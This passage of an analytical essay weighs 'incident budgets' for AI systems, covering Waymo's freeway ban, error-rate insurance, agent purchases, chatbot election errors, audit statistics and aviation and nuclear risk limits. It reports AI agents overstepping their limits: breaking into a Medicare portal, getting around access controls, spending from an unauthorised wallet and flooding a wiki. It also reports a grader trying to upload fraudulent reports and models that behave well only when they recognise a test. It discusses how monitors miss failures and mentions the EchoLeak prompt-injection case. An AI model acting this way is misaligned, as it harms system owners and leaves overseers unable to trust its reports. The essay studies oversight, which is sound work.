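Reimer's objection is harder to answer. Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so miles from several years ago may be weak evidence about the cars now on the road. Waymo replies that recent miles make up most of the total because the fleet has grown so quickly. That helps address gradual changes, but a bad update could cause a lot of harm before it noticeably changed an average over 271 million miles. A budget with a rolling 30-day period would detect the problem sooner, although an increase in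 rare kinds of crash would still take much longer to show up.

### Why did California close its freeways to Waymo?

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions.

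California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in every other market, but it still provides more than half a million rides a week on ordinary streets.

The DMV restricted Waymo's freeway operations mainly because the company's cars repeatedly entered construction zones. After incursions in May, Waymo paused its freeway service, filed a federal recall report describing more than a dozen such incursions, and made corrections. It gradually restored service from late July. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes a department spokesperson calling the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the incursions kept recurring where people were working.

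Waymo's good safety record doesn't cover the problem that concerns the regulator. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers only on surface streets, because it has too few freeway miles for a reliable result. The 82% figure is also based on injury rates, so driving into a construction site doesn't change it if nobody is hurt.

The DMV therefore reacted to a kind of event. In incident-budget terms, it treated driving into a work zone as a severe incident even when no one was injured, and it stopped tolerating these incidents when they continued after a fix. This is a sensible way to protect a small group. Road workers are a tiny share of the people a car passes, so an average across all traffic could hide a serious danger to them.

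Like the European rule on payment security checks, the DMV's freeway ban removed only the permission that had led to the incidents and left the rest of Waymo's service running. But European payment firms know their limit in advance, while the DMV hadn't published how many incursions would trigger a ban. It also hasn't given a date for lifting the ban. Waymo has to show that its cars can reliably detect construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and the department will judge the evidence.

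A written rule might allow one incursion, require a fix, and withdraw freeway permission if another followed within a certain number of miles. Waymo would then know the consequences in advance, and the public could check that the department treated every company alike. But regulators writing such a rule in the spring might not have thought of a car overtaking a police roadblock, and they need some discretion for failures they didn't foresee. California's new rules on emergency "do not enter" zones also rely on discretion. A company whose cars break the rules may face limits on its permit or a suspension "depending on the circumstances", according to Sierra Daily News.

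The bar also has drawbacks, because some passengers will now drive themselves, and people crash too. GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* quotes Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of state road safety officials, complaining in July that the public expects driverless cars to be flawless "while quietly accepting" the human record. His complaint is fair for city streets, but for freeways, nobody has published a comparison that shows whether the bar prevents more harm than it causes.

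### Insurance against a rising error rate

An insurer that promises to pay when an AI system makes too many mistakes has to define how many mistakes trigger a payment. Munich Re, a large German reinsurer, has sold this kind of cover since 2018 under the name aiSure. An AI company can use it to back a performance guarantee to its customers. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a similar product with insurers at Lloyd's of London. Press reports at the time gave the example of a chatbot whose share of correct answers fell from 95% to 85%.

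Suppose a shop's chatbot answers 100,000 questions a month, and tests before the policy starts show that 3% of its answers are wrong. The shop and its insurer agree on a limit of 5%, and the insurer will pay $20 for each wrong answer above it. If an update to the model pushes the error rate to 8%, the insurer owes $60,000 for that month:

(8% − 5%) × 100,000 × $20 = $60,000

The shop pays for the first 5,000 errors itself. The insurer wouldn't agree to a limit of 3%, because ordinary variation would push the error rate above that in about half of all months, even if the chatbot hadn't gotten worse. If the insurer thinks there is a 10% chance of six bad months in a year, it expects to pay out $36,000 and has to charge more than that. A shop could get a lower limit by paying more.

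To set the limit and the price, the insurer needs test results on questions like those customers will ask, and preferably a record of past performance. It also needs to know when the model changes, which a shop that rents its model may not know itself. The contract must also define a wrong answer, and the two sides have opposite interests in that definition. An insured shop gets paid for finding more errors, whereas a state that runs SNAP saves money by finding fewer. An independent reviewer checking a random sample would suit both sides better than a count by either one.

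An insurance policy based on the error rate doesn't help much with a single expensive error. One wrong answer that costs $1 million raises the rate by only 0.001 percentage points. The shop would need liability insurance for that loss, and ordinary liability policies may not cover it. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

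The payment also goes to the shop, as the policyholder. A customer who relied on the wrong answer gets nothing unless the shop owes compensation, and the chatbot can stay in use. The insurer may raise the premium or refuse to renew, which gives the shop a reason to fix the problem, but either step could be many months away.

### When an AI agent buys the wrong thing

Visa and Mastercard both announced programmes in 2025 that let AI agents pay by card. The agent gets a substitute card number that can carry restrictions, such as a maximum amount. Google proposed a related system in which the shopper digitally signs a record of what the agent may buy. These tools help prove what the shopper authorised, but they don't determine who should pay for a misunderstanding.

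Suppose a shopper asks an agent for size 9 running shoes under $100, and it buys size 6 for $95. The purchase is within the spending limit, and the shop has sent what the agent ordered. Under American law, a credit card payment is unauthorised only if the person making it lacked actual, implied or apparent authority. The shopper gave the agent that authority, so the argument for calling this fraud is weak. Unless the shop accepts returns or the agent's developer has promised a refund, the shopper probably bears the loss.

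Other versions of the same purchase would end differently. If the shop had listed the wrong size, it would be responsible, just as it would be if a person had placed the order. If a criminal had taken control of the agent, the shopper would have a much better claim that the payment was fraudulent. The hard cases are those where the agent misread an accurate listing or hidden text on a web page misled it. In those cases, the shopper, the shop and the bank may all be blameless, and the developer isn't one of the four businesses that handle a card payment.

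Visa's monitoring ratio counts fraud reports and disputes of every kind, so an agent's mistake counts if the shopper's bank files it as either. Suppose an online shop has 200,000 payments a month and a ratio of 135 basis points. If agents make 20,000 of those payments and shoppers dispute an extra 2% of them, the shop has 400 more cases and its ratio rises to 155, which is over Visa's limit in the United States. The shop could pay thousands of dollars in fees for mistakes it didn't make and couldn't prevent, so it might sensibly block agents.

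A dispute ratio for each agent would be better because it would put pressure on the agents making the purchases. Card networks could calculate it, since the substitute card numbers identify which agent made each purchase. An agent whose purchases led to too many disputes could then lose the right to buy without the shopper's approval. This would be close to a true incident budget, although it wouldn't count cases where shoppers keep the wrong item because complaining isn't worth the trouble.

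### Chatbots that give voters the wrong date

Before the American midterm elections in November 2026, the political consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 13.9% of the tools' answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's report. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline or turning up on the wrong day.

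Error rates varied widely between systems. Anthropic's Claude was wrong about one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four, and ChatGPT one in ten. For one Michigan district, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it got comparable results on the ordinary website (McQue, 2026, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*). Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

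Different tests also produce very different rates. In May, Forum AI found at least one factual error in nearly 36% of four chatbots' election answers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Its questions covered more than how to vote, and one of the chatbots, Grok, wasn't in the October test. A developer that promised to stay below 10% would therefore also have to name the test.

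No such promise covers these answers, so there is no limit to compare 13.9% with. There is no obvious human benchmark either. A fair one might be how often county election offices give wrong answers when voters phone with the same questions, but the October test didn't include that comparison. Even so, a developer could easily set a budget for this one subject. It could test the chatbot on a few hundred questions every week, check the answers against official sources, and allow no more than 1% of them to contain errors that might make someone lose their vote. Above that rate, the chatbot would stop answering and send people to their election office's website. Some voters would find this less convenient, but they could usually reach the official site with one click.

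### How the four compare

| System | Number | Measurement | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | No public limit for crashes or incursions | Compulsory crash reports, and mileage that Waymo volunteers | The regulator can withdraw permission |
| Insured AI systems | An error rate in the contract | Tests that both sides accept | The insurer pays the policyholder |
| Purchases by AI agents | Card networks' limits for merchants and their acquirers | Fraud reports and disputes | Fees, which may fall on a shop that did nothing wrong |
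| Chatbots' voting answers | None | Occasional tests by outsiders | Bad publicity |

The insured systems come closest to having a budget, but only because two companies needed to agree on a price. Road workers and voters aren't parties to these contracts. Most of the measurement needed for a Waymo budget already exists, and the DMV could add a limit on incursions without waiting for better crash statistics. The DMV would need Waymo's freeway mileage to turn the number of incursions into a rate, and a way to learn about incursions that nobody films.

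## Can AI incidents be counted well enough to hold anyone to a budget?

An incident rate is the number of failures divided by the number of tasks, and an operator needs both figures to keep to a budget. The failure count is usually too low because some failures go unnoticed, and often only the operator knows the number of tasks.

### Failures that raise no alarm

Bajaj classed 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning no alert fired and someone found the problem later through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The incidents come from court records, regulators' files, companies' own accounts and the press. Bajaj also wrote 14 composite cases based on anonymised company experience, but left them out of this count.

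The 53% is a weak guide to AI failures in general. About 81% of the 36 incidents were of high or critical severity, because minor ones seldom reach a court or a regulator. The sample probably omits errors that an alarm caught within seconds, and it necessarily omits failures that nobody discovered, so the true share could be lower or higher. Bajaj alone decided which incidents were silent. Five of the 19 silent incidents are failures of the monitoring itself, which Bajaj treats as silent by definition. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. The sample also includes the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which isn't AI.

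Whether a failure gets noticed seems to depend heavily on its type. None of the four infrastructure failures was silent, since a server that stops responding sets off ordinary alarms. A wrong answer doesn't set off those alarms because the server appears to be working normally.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents 22 silent failures over eight weeks in one personal-assistant system with about 40 scheduled jobs and 4,286 automated tests. The failures stayed silent for between 13 hours and 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. In one case the system saved an error page by mistake, and the language model turned it into a confident report about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face, while every test passed. Wu studied only silent failures, in a system that Wu also runs, so the study can't show how common they are. But it is a good reason not to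 assume that a system has had no incidents because its monitoring shows none.

### A breach that took 83 days to report

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved data that wasn't public. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing "billions" of past runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and staff first saw it the next day. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

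Under a quarterly budget that allowed no such breaches, OpenAI would have reported on 30 June that it had met the budget. It could have counted the breach in the third quarter, when the breach was found, but then a company that searched its old records thoroughly would use up its current allowance. Correcting the second quarter's figure is fairer, although any consequence then comes months late. The EU's code of practice for AI developers doesn't solve this, because its reporting deadlines start only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, as The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* explains.

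OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) says this breach happened during internal training and evaluation, so a budget for deployed systems wouldn't have covered it. That makes little difference to the portal's owner. A budget should cover every agent that can reach other people's systems, including agents a developer is still testing.

Searching old records is also expensive, which limits how much even a company that records everything can investigate. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026) reports that by early October OpenAI had notified six Australian government websites, and its review of 50 petabytes of records was costing more than $500,000 a day. At that price, a quarter-long search would cost about $45 million.

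### Why lists of incidents don't give rates

Public lists of AI incidents grow with publicity and disclosure as well as with failures. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has collected 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. According to *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 24 of the cases came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's reports on its own models. Anthropic's large share probably reflects how much it publishes more than how its models behave. Another 18 came from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting examples from more than 100 cases of cheating. Companies shared the other two anonymously.

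METR found no case in which an agent had effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught all 44 incidents. But an incident in which an agent did erase the evidence would be the least likely to appear on the list. METR acknowledges that it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't catch or report.

The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit project, had collected more than 1,200 incidents by October 2025. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, warns that the database depends on journalism and so contains too many attention-grabbing cases. One entry can also cover several separate harms. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, sorts news articles into incidents, hazards and background information. It classed research on deceptive behaviour in AI models as a hazard, but one article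 about that research as background (OECD, *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models*, 2025). The monitor's total therefore depends partly on how journalists write up the same event.

OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by 16 October 2026, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. Most of them date from May or June. The agents may have behaved worse in those months, or OpenAI may have searched those months hardest. The company learned of three of the four newly disclosed cases only in August or September, so more cases from the same period may well emerge.

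Counting also requires a rule for what makes one incident. In September, outside researchers reported finding roughly 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, where OpenAI's agents had been writing. OpenAI calls this "the wiki incident", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). It would count as one against a budget for incidents and roughly 17,000 against a budget for posts. An operator could reasonably group events that share a cause, as long as it also reports how many people or websites each incident affected. Without those figures, it could record a month of widespread failures as a single incident.

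### How many tasks were there?

OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. It would be meaningless to divide the 19 published cases by two billion and report an impressive-looking rate of about one per 100 million, because the 19 are only the cases OpenAI has found and published so far, and they may not all come from those runs.

OpenAI has given more useful figures for its internal coding agents. Over five months, its monitor checked tens of millions of runs. IT Brief UK reports that about 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the monitor, and that no real conversation set off the most severe alert. That is one moderate alert for every 20,000 runs or more. Converting this alert rate into a failure rate requires knowing how many failures the monitor misses.

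The monitor also flagged every case that employees had reported separately. This check is sensible but limited. If employees had reported 30 cases, a monitor that misses 10% of such failures would still have about a 4% chance of flagging all 30. People had also noticed these failures themselves, so they were presumably easier to detect.

Few companies publish even this much. *Mapping the unknown* (Alfi and Cone, 2026) reports that American companies' public filings discuss AI risks in generic language that reveals little about how often incidents happen. Operators could easily publish the number of tasks, since they usually have it already. Anyone can calculate Waymo's crash rate because the company voluntarily publishes its mileage.

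### What can a random audit prove?

An AI operator can look for silent failures by auditing random samples of its agents' logs, much as tax and benefit agencies audit returns and claims. Unlike the agencies, it can do this without burdening honest claimants, and it can draw a new sample every week. But serious AI failures should be far rarer than benefit overpayments, so most samples will contain none.

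Suppose an operator reviews *n* randomly chosen tasks and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean sample is:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* tasks falls to 5% when *pn* is about 3. An operator that sees none can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The Department for Work and Pensions reviewed 13,043 claims for its latest estimates. If an operator reviewed that many AI tasks and found no failures, it could be 95% confident only that the failure rate was below about 1 in 4,300.

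The rule holds only if reviewers notice every failure. If they catch 60% of failures, the operator has to divide the sample size by 0.6. HMRC scales up its auditors' findings with a non-detection multiplier for the same reason. The table also shows how many hours the reviews take at three minutes each.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tasks needed, perfect reviewers | Clean tasks needed, reviewers catch 60% | Hours of review at 60% |
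|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 250 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 500,000 | 25,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 5,000,000 | 250,000 |

Showing that the incident rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 15 people working for a year. Three minutes may also be too little time to review a task with hundreds of steps.

An operator can reduce this work by reviewing only the tasks where a serious failure is possible. Suppose only 5% of tasks let the agent delete records or move money, and every serious failure happens in those. An overall failure rate of 1 in 100,000 is then a rate of 1 in 5,000 among the risky tasks. Ruling out that rate takes 25,000 reviews (1,250 hours) instead of 500,000.

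The saving depends on sorting tasks correctly. An operator that sorted tasks by their instructions would probably have put the Medicare agent's job in the safe group, because research on medical spending sounds harmless. Operators would do better to sort by what the agent was able to do, and to keep a smaller random sample of the supposedly safe tasks.

Someone other than the operator should draw the sample, because some American states biased their reviews of food benefits. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as independent assessors of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Embedded assessors could also choose which logs to review.

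### When four incidents are too few to judge

Small numbers cause trouble even if the operator finds every failure. Suppose a company has a budget of four serious incidents a quarter. If incidents happen independently, the count will vary by chance around its long-run average:

| Incidents in the quarter | Chance if the system averages four (exactly on budget) | Chance if it averages eight (twice the budget) |
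|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | 63% | 10% |
| Five or more | 37% | 90% |
| Eight or more | 5% | 55% |

A rule that restricts the system after the fifth incident would penalize an operator that is exactly on budget in more than a third of quarters. Waiting for the eighth incident would reduce that to about 5%, but a system running at twice its budget would then go unrestricted almost half the time. Sampling error creates the same problem for states near a SNAP threshold.

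Counting over a longer period helps. The budget for a year is 16 incidents. If the limit were 22, a system on budget would exceed it in about 6% of years, and a system at twice the budget would stay within it in about 4%. But a dangerous system could run for months before anyone acted. For severe enough harms, the operator should accept some unnecessary stoppages and act on the lower number. It could also investigate after the fifth incident and restrict the system after the eighth.

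Incidents often aren't independent either. One faulty update can cause ten in an afternoon, which makes the quarterly count vary even more than the table suggests.

### Can another model do the checking?

An automated reviewer can read every task, so the operator no longer has to rely on a small sample. But it makes two kinds of error. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells software developers that its monitoring can miss problems and can flag legitimate activity. If the operator knows how often each happens, it can correct the count:

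true failure rate = (share of tasks flagged − false positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false positive rate)

Here the false positive rate is the share of correct tasks that the reviewer flags. Suppose the reviewer flags 3,000 of 1,000,000 tasks, or 0.3%. If it detects 80% of failures and wrongly flags 0.2% of correct tasks, the true failure rate is about 0.125%, or 1,250 failures. If the false positive rate is instead 0.25%, there are about 630 failures. The formula is therefore risky when failures are rare, because an error of 0.05 percentage points in the false positive rate can roughly halve the estimate.

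A safer method is to have people check the flags and a random sample of everything else. In the example, checking all 3,000 flags takes 150 hours and confirms about 1,000 failures. Reviewing another 20,000 unflagged tasks takes 1,000 hours and should find about five failures that the automated reviewer missed. Scaled up to all the unflagged tasks, those five imply about 250 missed failures, with a 95% range of roughly 80 to 580. The total is then between about 1,080 and 1,580. If people spent the same 1,150 hours on a random sample of all tasks, the range would be about 850 to 1,800. Automated review is therefore worth having, provided people keep checking the tasks it passes.

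The detection rate can differ between kinds of failure. In one case OpenAI disclosed, an agent got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. Forlini reports that the automated grader marked some of the agent's responses correct and others incorrect. In another case, on 6 October, a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found. An operator that uses models as reviewers should include the reviewers' failures in the budget.

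### Why an update restarts the count

A random audit measures only the version of the model that did the tasks. Suppose an operator reviews 10,000 tasks a week and its supplier updates the model every six weeks. The operator can then review 60,000 tasks per version. Even if the reviewers are perfect and find no failures, that is enough to show a failure rate below 1 in 20,000, but not below 1 in 100,000.

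The operator can sometimes reasonably carry over evidence from the old version when the change is small, but small changes can have surprising effects. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found that the model had become excessively flattering. The company said that several changes had each looked beneficial but may have caused the problem in combination.

Bajaj describes developers who noticed in March 2023 that GPT-4 was following instructions differently, although OpenAI had announced no update. They found out from one another on forums, which took about a week. An operator could not tell which tasks belong in the same count unless its supplier promised to notify it of every change.

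Slow discovery makes this worse. On 26 June 2026 a model from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol family spent money from a cryptocurrency wallet that its testers hadn't given it. OpenAI discovered this in September and published the case in October. By then it had a new flagship model, so restricting the old one would have achieved little.

### Why test results may not carry over

A developer can run 300,000 tests with far less effort than it would need to review 300,000 real tasks, because it can build the right answers into the tests. But advanced models can often tell when someone is testing them. If a model recognises 90% of the tests and always behaves well on those, only the other 30,000 are evidence of how it behaves in use. If it fails none of the tests, the developer can then conclude only that its failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, instead of below 1 in 100,000. The developer doesn't know what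 share of the tests the model recognises, so it can't make this correction with any confidence.

Failure rates from internal runs may also overstate the failure rate of the product that customers use. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal, for example, was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

Real use also produces situations that no tester thought of. In January 2026 OpenAI described a method that looks in users' reactions for signs that a model hasn't helped them, and said it can detect failures that the users don't notice. This should work quite well for conversations, but it is less promising for an agent that works alone overnight, because no user is there to react.

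### What should an incident report contain?

Better reports would make counts easier to check and compare. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan propose that each report include:

- the relevant parts of the agent's activity log, with private information removed
- the exact version of the model and of the system around it, with links to any published documentation
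- settings that investigators need to reproduce the incident, such as how much randomness the model used
- the tools the agent had, what it could do with them and what access they required

Developers would keep fuller records for investigators to request, including complete logs, the model's written reasoning and a list of changes in each version. The paper gives the example of EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email trick Microsoft's Copilot assistant into revealing private data. Public advisories describe the attack but omit the information needed to explain why Copilot complied.

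The version number matters most for a budget because it shows which count an incident belongs to. An operator could use the list of tools to calculate separate rates for agents that can delete records and agents that can only read them.

Wu would add how long the incident went undetected and who noticed it. An operator's count would be hard to judge without those two facts. A budget also needs the number of tasks run in the same period, which Ezell and colleagues don't ask for because they aim to find causes.

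Investigators can use logs only if the company still has them. In 2025 Anthropic kept customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its rules. OpenAI may have taken as long as 54 days to record the Medicare breach. Under a 30-day limit, the evidence of an incident like that could be deleted before anyone looked. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when agents do riskier work, such as making purchases. This would preserve more evidence, but it would also mean storing more private information.

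### Which tiers can an operator measure now?

Consider again the company whose agents complete 2,000,000 tasks a month, with allowances of 1,000 minor failures, five serious ones and no severe ones.

The company can measure the minor tier of incidents now. The allowance is 1 in 2,000, and estimating a rate of that size with a mix of automated review and random checks takes about a thousand hours of work a month. A customer could fairly hold the company to the result if an outsider drew the sample.

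The serious tier allows one failure in 400,000 tasks. Confirming that rate by random audit would mean reviewing at least 1.2 million tasks without finding a failure, so the company has to count the cases it learns of from complaints and automatic checks. It can estimate how many it misses by planting harmless imitations of failures. If its checks catch 70 of 100 planted disclosures and five real ones, the estimated real total is about seven. That is probably too low, because real failures may be harder to spot than the ones staff think to plant.

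For the severe tier, detecting incidents matters more than estimating their rate. A customer whose database disappears will usually complain within hours, and a rule that stops the agents after one deletion can be applied without estimating a rate. But an agent that reads a database without permission may leave no sign that the database's owner would notice. A limit of zero on such intrusions can be enforced only when somebody finds one, so a customer or regulator should also require a search for them, with logs kept for long enough, a minimum number of risky tasks reviewed each month, and a published detection rate for deliberately planted failures.

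## Which AI harms cannot be treated like fraud losses?

An institution can tolerate a steady rate of fraud when the losses have five features. Each loss is small compared with the institution's income. There are many of them, so last year's total is a good guide to next year's. They are mostly independent, so they don't all come at once. They are sums of money, so the institution can add them up and weigh them against the cost of fraud checks. And someone can repay the victim.

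Even fraud doesn't always fit. A stolen list of card numbers can cause thousands of frauds in a week, and the Robodebt refunds came too late for the people who had killed themselves. But most fraud losses come close, and so do many AI failures:

| Condition | An AI failure that meets it | An AI failure that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Small | A £20 refund to the wrong customer | Help with a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals |
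| Numerous | Wrong dates on invitations | A kind of disaster that has never happened |
| Independent | Mistakes caused by oddly worded requests | A faulty update that reaches every customer in one afternoon |
| Measured in money | An overcharge | A lost vote or a leaked medical record |
| Repayable | A wrong purchase that the shop takes back | A death |

Repayment also depends on the victim knowing whom to ask. A retailer's customers can complain to the retailer, but the road workers whom Waymo's cars endangered had no contract with Waymo. An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian agency's portal, and the agency couldn't have claimed repayment until it learned of the breach.

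### Copies of one model fail together

In a hypothetical group of 10,000 shops, each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious failure on any day. If each shop relies on its own staff and failures are independent, about one shop fails per day, and ten or more fail on the same day roughly once in 25,000 years. If all the shops instead use the same AI model, with a flaw that affects every copy at once, almost every day passes without a failure, but all 10,000 shops fail together about once in 27 years.

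The average failure rate and each shop's own risk are the same in both cases, so a shop that kept an incident budget would notice no difference. Only the model's developer, or someone else who can observe many of the shops, could tell that the failures would coincide.

Real systems fall between these extremes, because shops give their agents different tools and instructions. A developer can reduce the danger by sending each update to 1% of shops first, which limits the first day's damage to 100 of them. This offers less protection against a deliberate attack, since a trick that works on one copy of the agent will often work on the rest.

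### Within budget every month

The company described earlier has agents that complete 2,000,000 tasks a month, and it allows 1,000 minor failures, five serious ones and no severe ones. Suppose it also has a 1 in 2,000 chance each month of contributing to a disaster that costs $1 billion.

| Failure | Expected number per month | Cost of each | Expected harm per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 900 | $5 | $4,500 |
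| Serious | 4 | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Disaster | 0.0005 | $1 billion | $500,000 |

If minor and serious failures stay at these levels, the company has a 97% chance of going five years without exceeding any allowance. Yet the possible disaster accounts for 92% of the expected harm. Reducing the chance of disaster by less than 0.5% of its current value would save as much as halving the minor failures, which would save $2,250 a month.

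A company also learns very little about its risk of disaster from five clean years. If its monthly risk were 1 in 20,000, it would have a 99.7% chance of such a record, and if the risk were 1 in 200, it would still have a 74% chance. The expected harm from disaster is $50,000 a month in the first case and $5 million in the second.

The company's owners may not share the public's priorities. If the company is worth $50 million, that is the most they can lose, so their expected loss from the disaster is $25,000 a month. For them, the serious failures are the bigger problem.

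### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Other industries have set limits for disasters too rare to count. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allows a failure less often the more harm it would do. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) gives these upper limits for large aircraft:

| Severity | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins | About 1 in 1,000 |
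| Major | Much smaller margins, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, normally with loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowance by a factor of 100.

The last figure dates from the 1960s, when British regulators were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them, which gave one in 10 million. Checking every hazard against a combined total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the allowance equally:

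1 in 1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000

The number is therefore based on a rough accident rate, a rough share and a convenient assumption. The FAA has kept it because aircraft designed this way have had an acceptable safety record.

No manufacturer can test an aircraft for a billion hours before selling it, so engineers estimate how often each part fails and calculate how often the failures would combine. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, which is within the limit of once in a billion hours. But if 1% of the failures have a cause that disables both units, such as a fire or a maintenance mistake, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours, which is 100 times too often. The FAA therefore expects manufacturers to check for shared causes instead of assuming independence.

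The FAA doesn't accept a calculated probability on its own. With narrow exceptions, it prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer believes that failure to be. Even a calculated probability of one in a billion isn't enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen. For some evacuation equipment, the FAA couldn't define the scenarios well enough to calculate a probability, so it requires particular design features or reliability tests instead. Such requirements may suit AI better than a one-in-a-billion limit.

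### Nuclear limits

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based its 1986 safety goals on the risks people already face. A nearby resident's risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of death from all other accidents. With an accidental death rate of about 5 in 10,000 a year, the limit is one in 2 million a year. A similar goal covers cancer.

Nobody can observe a risk that small, so regulators also use a more practical benchmark, that damage to a reactor's core should happen less than once in 10,000 reactor-years. A fleet of 100 reactors that barely met this benchmark would have core damage about once a century. Plant operators list the events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and estimate the chance that each safety system then fails.

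Britain has two limits for nuclear plants. A risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable", according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026). The limits date from a document that the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, published in 1988 after a long public inquiry into a new reactor. The document compared nuclear risks with familiar ones, and 1 in 10,000 was roughly the yearly risk of dying on the road.

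Between the limits, an operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. In British law this means adopting a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If "grossly" means ten times, the operator must spend up to £10 million to prevent £1 million of expected harm. This is the marginal rule for fraud checks, deliberately biased towards safety. An operator below the upper limit still has duties, whereas a merchant just below Visa's limit owes nothing and can stop improving.

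The British regulator also treats one large accident differently from many small ones. Its 2001 guidance, *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is likely to happen more often than once in 5,000 years.

### Why can't testing confirm such rates?

By the rule of three, engineers would have to run a system for three billion hours, or about 342,000 years, without a failure to be 95% confident that it fails less than once per billion hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli, two NASA researchers, used similar arithmetic in 1993 to argue that nobody could establish such low failure rates for software by testing it. Writing several versions of the program doesn't solve this problem, because engineers would need just as much testing to show that the versions fail independently.

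Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They showed that, with no other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. Evidence about how carefully the programmers worked helps, but not by a factor of thousands.

A developer can run a million copies of an AI agent at once and collect three billion hours of testing in about four months. But those hours count only if the tests resemble real use, including the conditions that would cause a disaster. A million copies working through ordinary tasks may never encounter those conditions.

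The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of complex aircraft systems may be impossible. It lets manufacturers rely partly on a disciplined design process, in which they specify what the system must do and verify that the design does it. Developers of language models can't follow this process closely, because training produces much of a model's behaviour without anyone having specified it.

Using a second model to check the first raises the independence problem again. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment with 27 programs that different people had written to the same specification. They ran each program on a million test cases, and the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two AI models with similar training data could easily share blind spots too.

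### How companies and the EU define unacceptable risk

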